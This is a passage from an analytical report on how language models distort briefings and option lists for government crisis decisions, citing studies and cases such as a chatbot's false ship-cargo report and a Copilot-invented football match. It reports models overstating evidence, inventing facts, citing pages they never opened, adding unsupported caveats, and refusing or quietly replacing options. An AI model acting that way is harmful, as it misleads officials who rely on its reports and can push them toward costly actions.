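They also suggest that the general pattern may come from the people who rate sample answers during training, who may prefer broad, confident answers to precise, hedged ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified statements such as "the drug is effective". It raises the possibility that models overrate the credibility of such statements and therefore use them too freely. Both explanations are plausible but unproven.

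These results have three limitations. Peters and Chin-Yee count a change of tense as overgeneralization, though many readers would forgive it. The human writers were experts writing for other experts, so press officers or hurried staff might have done worse. The main limitation is that the models are old. The last tests were in March 2025, and the developers have since released successors to all ten models.

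Newer models still overstate, though some do it much less than others. In a test published in October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues measured "smoothing", which they define as drawing conclusions that are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. Depending on the set of questions, 23 to 32% of the conclusions by the two GPT-5.6 versions were overstated seriously enough to mislead (a score of 3 or higher). The range was 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. The order of the companies has changed since Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for its caution. The two tests differ in many ways, but an office that chose its model based on the 2025 results would have reason to test again.

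The shares are probably too high, because an AI model did the scoring and a person who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's findings of serious overstatement. The questions were also about science, not foreign navies.

In one pattern, the systems combined several findings, each with some support, into a conclusion that no source had tested. In a briefing, for example, one cable might report that tugboats are available and another that insurers will pay for damage, and the summary might conclude that shipping can resume. Singha Roy and colleagues also noticed more smoothing when the question was which of two approaches was more promising. That question, like "Which of these options is best?", presupposes a winner, and qualifications make it harder to name one.

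Two of the systems produced fewer seriously overstated conclusions when they rewrote their reports with the full text of the cited documents and instructions to match each claim to its evidence. The share fell from 29% to 12% for Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 version, and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. The instructions or the documents alone reduced it much less. The advice from 2025 not to ask for accuracy therefore looks too simple, because a detailed instruction can help if the model also has the material it needs to follow it.

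Some of the newest models make the opposite error and add unsupported caveats. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rewrite 77 paragraphs from scientific papers to hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added the most caveats that had no basis in the paragraph. It also denied or withdrew 7.9% of the claims, which the other models hardly ever did. None of the models added such caveats when asked only to polish the text.

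Two doctoral students checked some of the changes against the full papers. They found most of the withdrawals justified because the original claims were too strong, but of the 60 added caveats they checked, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Rewriting a paragraph is different from summarizing, but GPT-6 Astra also added caveats when it wrote from a bare list of results, with at least one unsupported caveat in every paragraph of discussion. A staff member who asks for a memo that will survive the deputies' questions may get doubts that no analyst raised. The leader can't tell these from the attaché's doubts, which rest on something he saw.

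### Tone, position and minority views

Framing is wording that changes the impression a text gives without changing its facts. For example, "the navy will stay until Thursday" and "the navy will leave by Thursday" give the same date, but the first sounds like bad news. Short summaries are prone to framing because their tone depends on the few sentences the model keeps. A summary of a cable with ten calm sentences and two alarming ones might sound calm, alarming or anything in between.

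Alessa and colleagues tried to count how often this happens. They had four small models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and another model labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. The rates ranged from 22 to 26% for the interviews and from 14.5 to 34.5% for the reviews, where Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did far worse than the other models.

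One in five summaries changed the tone of the original, but few turned good news into bad or the reverse. In the interviews, less than 1% of each model's summaries did so. Most changes were between neutral and negative. Up to 8.6% of summaries made a neutral interview negative, and 9 to 13% made a negative one neutral. Some of these may only be borderline texts that moved from one category to the other. The study had no human summaries for comparison and didn't test its assumption that the changes would affect readers, and all four models are now far out of date. It shows that weak models often change the tone of what they summarize, but it doesn't show how often a government's own tools do so.

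The same study tested whether summaries drew unevenly on different parts of a text by dividing each original into thirds and measuring how similar the summary was to each. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly more similar to the beginning than to the middle. This is a small effect, and it may not be an error, because people often say the important things first. The texts were no more than 4,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) long, while a batch of cables can be many times longer.

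Earlier research, which Alessa and colleagues review, found a related weakness when models work with many documents. Models answered questions more accurately when the answer was in an early or late document than when it was in the middle. However, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a test of 18 models that summarized public opinion, detected no meaningful effect from changing the order of the opinions. The models' summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but adding more after that made no difference.

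A bigger problem with systems that search for their own sources is that they may not open the documents. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. The rest of the time, the systems worked from excerpts in the search results, which for Luna were typically about 585 characters, or roughly a paragraph. A caveat on page four of an embassy report won't reach the leader if the system read only the first paragraph. An analyst can avoid this problem by pasting the full cables into the request.

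Summaries can lose minority views for a different reason, which is that they collect what many sources have in common. "The embassy expects the navy to leave by Thursday" leaves out the attaché's dissent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested this with two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. For each question, 1,000 Americans wrote down their opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Language models then summarized the answers, and a program trained on human ratings scored how well the summaries represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

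All 18 models represented minority opinions less well than majority opinions. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by only about 0.07 in their overall scores. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers split the opinions at random instead, so group size did not cause it. The scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters, though better than any general-purpose model did.

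It can be fair to give a rare view less space in a summary of public opinion, but intelligence is different because a lone dissenting agency may have a source that the others lack. If five agencies think the navy is exercising and a sixth thinks it is preparing a blockade, a leader who reads only that "agencies assess" an exercise won't know to ask about the sixth agency's view.

### Whether people summarize better

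People also omit, exaggerate and slant, so the models' faults alone don't show whether a government should prefer human drafts. Readers in a 2023 experiment by Pu and colleagues preferred model summaries to human ones, and the researchers concluded that conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that model summaries of news were about as good as those professional freelancers wrote for the study. Other researchers counted fewer factual errors in model summaries than in human ones.

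Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They compared human summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The summaries covered Chinese fiction, popular science, news from several sources, videos of academic talks, and European Union law in 24 languages. Three readers judged each set without knowing which summaries were human, and ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the material.

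The separate ratings may explain why the earlier studies disagree. On a five-point scale, readers rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. But they rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Liu and colleagues argue that when an experiment asks only which summary people prefer, smooth writing can outweigh missing content. The human summaries were shorter on average, so length does not explain why readers found them more informative.

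Studies disagree about factual errors because they define them differently. Many earlier studies counted anything not in the source as an error. Human writers often add background, such as where a town is, so this method counts true additions as errors. When Liu and colleagues checked claims against outside sources instead, the human summaries were slightly more accurate than the models' summaries, with an average lead of 0.04 to 0.13 across models and methods.

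This is the best recent evidence for human drafters, but it has limits. Liu and colleagues took most of the human summaries from existing collections, written by people ranging from paid crowd workers to experts, and nobody was writing under time pressure in a crisis. Newer models have since come out. The study also included no classified cables and no leaders as readers. A careful analyst with enough time will probably still write a more informative summary than a model. An exhausted analyst with 20 minutes and 300 cables may not, but no study in this group tested that case.

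### Summaries of summaries

The briefing a leader reads is usually a summary of other summaries. An embassy condenses its conversations into a cable, a regional desk condenses the cables, an interagency group condenses the desks' papers, and someone on the leader's staff condenses the result. If models do several of these steps, the losses from each one add up.

Suppose, for illustration, that each layer of summarizing has an 80% chance of keeping a given caveat, independently of the other layers. The chance that the caveat remains is then about 51% after three layers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 33% after five. Each summary can therefore look good on its own while the process loses about half of the caveats over three layers. The chance that two independent caveats both remain after three layers is only about 26%. To keep 80% of caveats through three layers, each layer would have to keep about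 93% of them.

Real layers are not independent, so more caveats can survive than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose half of all caveats are so prominent that every drafter keeps them, while the other half have a 60% chance of surviving each layer. The first layer still keeps 80% on average, but after three layers 61% remain instead of 51%, because the caveats that survive the first layer are mostly the prominent ones, which later drafters also keep.

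Ghafouri and Ferrara saw this pattern in their library story. After 100 retellings, about 9 of the 26 items remained, and nearly all of the loss occurred in the first 20 retellings. But hedges were among the fragile items. If half of the hedges disappear at each step, only one in eight survives three layers. The loss is also greater when each layer has less space than the one before, as usually happens on the way to a leader. In another test, they used a text that presented three views on data privacy. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived to the end of the chain, and 41% of the final texts no longer mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs.

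The chains also evened out how certain the texts sounded. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely sure. The versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, but after 100 retellings all ten were close to 4.4. If something similar happens on the way to a leader, a rumor and a well-documented report will sound about equally reliable. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports the same weakness in a shorter chain, where one AI agent interviewed a person, another extracted the information and a third answered questions about it. Each handover lost or distorted information, and the last agent presented facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

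Using a mix of models doesn't by itself prevent distortion. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly used chains of translations, found that longer chains distorted the text more and that adding languages or models often made the damage worse. Decades of research show that people also simplify stories and drop expressions of doubt when they retell them. Ghafouri and Ferrara had no human chain for comparison, so their results don't show whether a series of analysts would have kept more of the library story.

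Extra passes can also improve a summary if they go back to the source. In *Chain of Summaries* (2025), a model repeatedly tested its summary with questions about the document and revised it to cover what was missing. Other models answered questions about the document better with the final versions than with ordinary model summaries. Unlike in a normal chain of briefings, the original stayed available throughout.

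A careful final step can't restore lost details without the original. At the end of their chains, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to present the library story to a human reader, and the average number of surviving items rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. A staff member who polishes the final page for the leader has the same problem. If the regional desk dropped the attaché's disagreement on Monday, the staff member can't restore it on Tuesday unless someone reopens the cable.

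## How a chatbot's answer becomes an official report

A staff member can reopen the cable behind a sentence only if they know which cable it came from. A statement's provenance is the record of the sources, people and tools that produced it. With this record, the staff member can trace the claim about Thursday to two harbor officials in ten minutes, instead of having only the claim and the letterhead above it to go on.

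### From a guess to a document

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying. The chatbot has only a partial cargo list and a few intercepted messages, which don't settle the matter, so it writes a likely answer. The analyst can still see that this is a machine's guess, because it appears in a chat window under the question.

The analyst then asks the chatbot to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The new text has a heading, numbered paragraphs and a classification marking, and the guess appears in the same official prose as everything else. If the analyst pastes in only the conclusion, the model cannot detect that the evidence was thin.

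Next, the analyst sends the report out. The question to the chatbot and its first answer stay in the analyst's account, while the recipients get a document with a number and the name of a command. They may cite it in their own reports, and an office that receives two of those reports may think two sources agree. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it was a problem for them long before AI.

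Recipients who can't see a report's history tend to judge it by its form. This used to be a reasonable shortcut, because writing a correctly formatted report took training and time. Suppose a desk receives 100 reports, 80 of them reliable. Without AI, 76 of the reliable reports and 4 of the unreliable ones follow the format perfectly, since people who are careless about sources are often careless about format too. A reader who trusts every perfectly formatted report is wrong about 4 in 80, or 5%. If AI formats all 100 perfectly, the same reader is wrong about 20%. The reports are as reliable as before, but their form no longer helps the reader pick out the bad ones.

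### The Chinese ship

Something very similar happened in the US military in spring 2026, according to CNN. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 18, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

The report began with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* quotes CNN as saying that the chatbot combined "open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence", meaning intercepted communications. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related.

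CNN's sources did not explain how the chatbot got from the manifest to a weapons program. It may have joined facts that were each true. An intercepted message might mention a shipment of valves, and a public website might say that uranium enrichment plants use valves of that kind. Neither shows that these valves were going to such a plant. Mixing secret and public material also hides which part of the conclusion is weak, because a reader who sees a secret marking may assume that the secret source supports all of it.

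The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format and distributed the result. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the result as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated it as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship.

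Israel National News reports that four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

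One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though the latter is that person's judgment of what might have followed. The Maritime Executive's prediction that a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident seems safer.

All of CNN's sources are unnamed, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, but the difference may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The real cargo is also unknown, which matters more because it would show what kind of error the chatbot made. If the ship was carrying industrial pumps that could also serve a weapons program, the chatbot read too much into an ambiguous item,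 as a nervous human might, whereas if the cargo was furniture, it made something up.

### The football match that never took place

A British case is much better documented, because the police inspectorate and a parliamentary committee both examined it. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group on a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group, which includes the city council and the emergency services, considers whether events at the stadium will be safe. The police rated the match as high risk, and the group decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend.

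The police intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place. In early January 2026, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that his force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. Within days he wrote to the committee that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and that he had given his earlier answer in good faith.

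Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's intelligence for the Home Secretary and reported that same month. He found several inaccuracies, including the West Ham match. He also concluded that the force had overstated the threat from Maccabi's supporters and had shown confirmation bias by collecting evidence for a ban it already favored. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired that week.

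Guildford's correction may be the clearest evidence in either case that the source of a claim had been lost. Almost three months after the ban, when Parliament asked, the head of the force still didn't know which tool had produced a sentence in its own intelligence. The difference between the two tools matters because a search result normally links to a page that someone can open, and a page about this match would have been hard to find because the match never took place.

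### Why the checks came late or failed

Both errors would have been easy to check. Anyone in Birmingham with a phone could have looked up West Ham's past matches. The claim about the ship's cargo was harder to check because few people had access to the intercepts, but someone could have asked the analyst how they knew what was on board.

The US officials found their error with aircraft already in the air, while the Birmingham force did not correct its error in the three weeks between the ban and the match, so lack of time doesn't explain both failures. The officials had a reason to check, although CNN's account does not make clear what it was. An operation against a Chinese ship is dangerous enough that someone may want to see the evidence again before giving the final order. A ban on football supporters has no similar point at which someone would recheck the evidence, and a past match is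 too ordinary a detail to arouse suspicion.

The readers in both cases also had reason to think that someone else had done the checking. A safety group relies on the police for intelligence, as a commander relies on analysts. This works if someone earlier in the chain is responsible for checking. But US officials told CNN that there is no single set of standards for verifying AI-generated information, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Different parts of the government use different tools and safety rules. TechRadar adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the ship report went through, or whether the analyst realized that the chatbot had added its own interpretation.

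Pressure to publish quickly makes checking less likely. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, says that even veteran intelligence officials who broadly support military AI made this complaint. Several sources also said that younger analysts are used to these tools and more likely to trust them without enough scrutiny, but CNN's sources gave no figures to support this impression.

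The false statements had very different effects on the options. The one about the ship created the option of boarding it, because the military had no evident reason to board a Chinese vessel without nuclear components on it. It also made doing nothing look much worse, because the components would then reach their buyer. As in the agenda-setter examples, a commander who believed the statement would have accepted risks that the true facts could not justify.

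The invented West Ham match added support to an option that was already being considered. The police case for a ban also rested on disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024, so the safety group might well have reached the same decision even if it had discovered that the West Ham match was invented. This makes the error less harmful but also harder to catch. In the manifest case, by contrast, the reason for the operation disappeared when officials discovered what the chatbot had done.

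### Whether people make the same mistakes

Besides the match that Copilot invented, the Birmingham intelligence exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam, including the size of the Dutch police operation. The Dutch police disputed its account. Nobody has attributed these other errors to Copilot. The same people handled them as handled the invented match, and they supported the same conclusion and probably mattered more to the decision. Banning Copilot would not have removed them.

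Every step that removed the ship report's history has also occurred without a language model, when human drafters turned a single bad source into many official reports. Around 2000, an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out about a hundred reports based on them, although American officers had not been able to question him. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims at the United Nations in February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that Curveball had made them up.

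Correct information can also fail to reach the people who need it. A US missile strike in late February 2026 hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the target as a school and that its systems did not share information with each other, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. AI helped choose targets in that war, but in this case a person had correctly identified the school and the information didn't reach those planning the strike.

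Even the news coverage of the ship case contains errors of this type. CNN reported components linked to a nuclear weapons program, which became "nuclear arms on board" in TechRadar's headline. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that a special operations analyst discovered the use of AI, whereas in the other accounts the analyst was the one who had used it. But both articles name CNN as their source, so a reader can compare them with the original and see what changed. Readers of the ship report had no such pointer to the chatbot. (The CIA, by contrast, announced its own AI-written report as such.)

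The AI versions are worse in two ways. The Curveball reports began with a person whom investigators could eventually find and question. A chatbot asked why it mentioned West Ham will write a new plausible answer that may not describe how it produced the first one, so only a saved record of the conversation and the documents would help. The AI versions also take less effort to produce. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." A person who puts a nonexistent match into a police document has usually either lied or confused it with a real one, but a chatbot can invent one in a few seconds while doing what an honest officer asked.

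### What two cases can show about frequency

These cases show that an AI error can get past existing checks and reach people who are about to act on it. Estimating how often this happens would require the number of AI-assisted reports and the number of those with serious errors, and neither is public. According to TechRadar, staff entered tens of millions of prompts into GenAI.mil within five months, but the ship chatbot was probably a different system because it drew on secret intercepts.

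The known cases are also an unusual selection, because an error becomes public only if someone notices it and someone then talks. If people noticed half of all serious errors and one in ten of those reached a reporter, each published case would represent about 20 errors. If people noticed nearly all of them and most leaked, each would represent one or two. One of CNN's sources said that such errors were not isolated in the intelligence community, which favors a higher number but isn't enough to estimate it.

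The cases also don't show that AI-assisted reports are wrong more often than human ones. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and a strike in Minab, Iran, and to look for undisclosed failures in AI targeting. In their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they write that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Human analysts have never met a standard of zero errors. A more useful investigation would draw a random sample of reports written with and without AI, trace the main claims in each to their sources, and count how many claims have no source.

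## Which options a model puts on the list

A language model can also draft the option list quickly. How much this helps depends on how different the options are and on what is missing from the list.

### How a model arrives at an option

A model writes an option the way it writes a summary, one likely word at a time. When asked how to respond to the closed strait, it will tend to propose naval escorts if the texts it learned from usually mention them in such crises. A government guarantee for the shipowners' insurance might work as well, but the model is less likely to propose it. If a staff member repeats the request in a new chat, the model calculates the same probabilities, so it will usually propose escorts again in slightly different words.

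After a model learns to predict text, its developer trains it on sample answers and people's ratings, which can make the most likely option even more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose this later training squares each option's probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table shows the effect on four options if a staff member asks for one option at a time.

| Option | Chance per request, before | Chance per request, after | Chance of seeing it in ten requests, before | Chance of seeing it in ten requests, after |
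|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts | 50% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Protest | 25% | 18% | 94% | 86% |
| Rerouting | 20% | 11% | 89% | 70% |
| Insurance guarantee | 5% | 0.7% | 40% | 7% |

The model still "knows" about the insurance guarantee, but someone who asks ten times will probably never see it.

Real models can be more lopsided than this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on tasks in which every option should have come up equally often, and more than 94% of the requests returned the same one. As the title indicates, the models could still describe the distribution they failed to produce. This suggests asking for many options in a single reply, along with how likely each one is, instead of repeatedly asking for one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists this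 among the remedies. A single reply also keeps the earlier options in the text the model is continuing, which makes it less likely to repeat them.

Researchers disagree about which part of training narrows a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that raters favor typical answers even when less typical ones are equally correct, so a model that learns their preferences perfectly also learns this bias. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found that the largest change in three open model families came earlier, when developers trained the models on sample answers. Before that training, the models had often already ranked the popular answer first. Narrowing is not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports models whose answers were more varied than the data they were supposed to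 match.

### The Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI and human options in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build planning tools, and military crews work on the same kind of problem without those tools. Published accounts loosely describe the tools as AI or algorithms, so some may not have been language models.

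In DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, told reporters that the AI generated 10 courses of action in "roughly eight seconds", while staff needed about 16 minutes for three. He added that not all of the AI's plans would work, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle; in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the AI proposing a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

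The official account is more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Air Force public affairs writer Henley reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". This fits Claude's remark only if the staff's plans also had faults, and he gave no error rate for them. Henley adds that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. Most of these were presumably combinations of the same few aircraft and weapons, so the list would provide backups if an aircraft broke down but fewer than 300 distinct ideas.

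DASH 3 followed that fall, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems were broader, such as moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged or protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The crews typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Henley calls these "initial results" in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

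The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the human crews in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average of each, but the Air Force's article doesn't give those figures. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports further caveats from Ohlund. The organizers deliberately put the crews under stress and chose problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews and the tools received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered some of what they had read. The company behind the best tool cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that its software could process them. None of the tools was ready for operational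 use, and generating options is only one of 13 steps in the program's planning model.

Some of these conditions make the test more relevant to a crisis, when staff are also stressed, short of time and facing something new. But the clean data make it less relevant, because nobody will have cleaned up the cables that staff receive in a real crisis.

After the program ran a larger experiment in May 2026, Ohlund said AI could "substantially expand the volume of viable options" for commanders, but *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that the analysis was still under way.

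All of these problems were tactical, so planners could check the answers. They could look up whether an aircraft had enough fuel to reach its target and whether a sensor worked through cloud, and each option only had to meet a goal the commander had already set. For a list of strategic options, a score of 97% would have no agreed meaning. Whether escorts would reopen the strait depends on how another government reacts, and ministers may disagree about whether reopening it is worth the risk of a clash. Even afterwards, the leader learns only what happened under the chosen option.

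The tactical score also covers only the plans on the list. A tool that wrote 30 workable versions of one airstrike and missed a much better plan would still have scored 100%.

### Ten options that amount to two

One way to separate number from variety is to group the options that are versions of the same idea and work out each idea's share of the list, p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective number of options is then

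N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If a model's list of ten options contains seven kinds of naval escort, one protest, one rerouting plan and one insurance guarantee, the four types make up 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the list. The squares of these shares add up to 0.52, and dividing 1 by 0.52 gives the equivalent of about 1.9 distinct options. A person's list of one escort plan, one protest and one rerouting plan has three shares of one third, whose squares add up to one third, so the same calculation gives 3.

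The result depends on someone's judgment of what counts as the same idea. An admiral may see a large difference between an American escort and an allied one, where a finance minister sees none. The formula also undervalues the model's list for a leader who reads all ten options, because they contain four ideas to choose from, one more than the human list.

But leaders seldom get ten options. If an aide cuts the list to three at random, the insurance guarantee has a 30% chance of staying on it, and there is a 29% chance that all three options are escorts. An aide who takes repetition as a sign of importance will produce a list of only escorts more often.

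### Whether other models would offer something else

If the staff asked ten models once each instead of asking one model ten times, the answers might still be similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much models differ on open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They studied more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail, each of which answered 100 requests 50 times. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

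Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a topic and a format. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32% of the pairs above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but less than the raw scores suggest.

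They also dispute the claim by Jiang and colleagues that the metaphors fell into two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a new sample from 15 models, a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, followed by many rarer images. For option lists, this means that unusual ideas do turn up, and someone who looks through enough answers can find them.

The original study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds them in a test covering 23 models and 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Switching models therefore gave more variety than asking the same model again, but people's answers varied most.

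Parikh avoids the problem of scoring whole texts by asking for single words. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and oak made up 95% of the trees. For 14 categories, Parikh compared each model's most frequent answer with the first answers of US students from around 2004. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The students' second choices were almost absent from the models' answers. For example, 14% of students named orange as their first fruit, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. If policy options behave in the same way, the second most obvious response to a crisis may be missing from a model's list, not just ranked lower.

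Asking for something unusual adds less variety than one might expect. When Parikh asked 44 models for a fruit, they named four different ones. When asked for an unusual fruit, they named 12, but 44% of the answers were durian and the top three fruits made up 84%. Offices that ask for an unconventional response to the closed strait might therefore all get the same one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the two strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance.

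Letting the model reason before it answers doesn't help either. Of the 25 models in which Parikh could turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Staff would probably leave it on for an important memo.

Results about fruits and metaphors may not carry over to foreign policy. A request about the strait comes with cables whose details differ from one crisis to the next, and those details may lead the model away from its usual answers. Agreement can also be a good sign, because competent drafters will all propose escorts if escorts are clearly the best response. Similar lists do harm when they leave out an option the leader would have preferred.

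### What never reaches the list

A model can leave out even an ordinary option if staff tell it to rely only on the documents provided. That rule is sensible for a summary because it discourages invented facts, but in an option list it excludes every idea that no document mentions. If 300 cables discuss warships and none discusses insurance, a model that follows the instruction will leave out the insurance guarantee. An office could avoid this by asking for the facts in one request and for the options in another that doesn't have the restriction.

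People who draft option lists also start with the options that come to mind first. When President Kennedy's advisers first met about the Soviet missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962, they talked mostly about air strikes. The naval blockade he eventually chose won support over the following days. A list drafted in the first hour, by people or by a model, might have contained little besides different kinds of air strike.

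A model may also refuse to write an option, or be unable to argue for it properly. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, tested what range of political positions models would argue for. They asked 27 models to write an essay on each of 62 political statements, then repeated this with the models in eight extreme roles, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. Another model judged which side each essay took, and the results marked out an area on a map with economic and social axes.

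The share of the map a model covered ranged from 0.3% for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only eight models covered more than half. Most models did not produce extreme authoritarian arguments even in an authoritarian role, and they rarely argued for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. Coverage can grow between versions, as it did from 23.6% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to 62.5% for its later GPT-5-mini.

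Newer models have since replaced most of the models in the study, and answers to a political questionnaire are weak evidence of how a model would handle a naval crisis. Still, the study shows that an office's choice of model can determine which positions get a written case. When given no role, Gemini 2.0 Flash took left-wing and liberal positions, yet it covered the widest range when asked to argue for others. A view missing from a model's default output may therefore be available on request, but someone has to think to ask for it.

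Staff can see when a model refuses outright to write about an option such as sabotage. But if they ask for five options and the model replaces sabotage with a second kind of diplomatic protest, they may not notice the omission, because the list still has five entries and looks complete.

When a leader asks a model for "three options short of force," the options it leaves out are hard to notice. Nobody is there to defend them, even if a lawyer or an admiral reviews the list and catches a flaw in one of the options on it.

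### The case for letting models write the menu

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, a proposal written for the 2024–25 presidential transition. In it, Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias suggest adapting a language model to the council's archived decision memos and records of past debates, and combining these with current intelligence. The model would summarize earlier arguments and draft questions for the departments, whose answers would help staff put together a "menu of response options". The State Department, the Treasury and others would also supply data on their current programs, so that the options could draw on what each department can do.

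This would address one of the main reasons options go missing. The insurance guarantee may not appear in any cable on the strait, but the Treasury may have a full folder on it from the last shipping crisis. Old memos also record options that an earlier president turned down but that might suit the current one. Because the model drafts questions for the departments, people can still add ideas that it would never have written.

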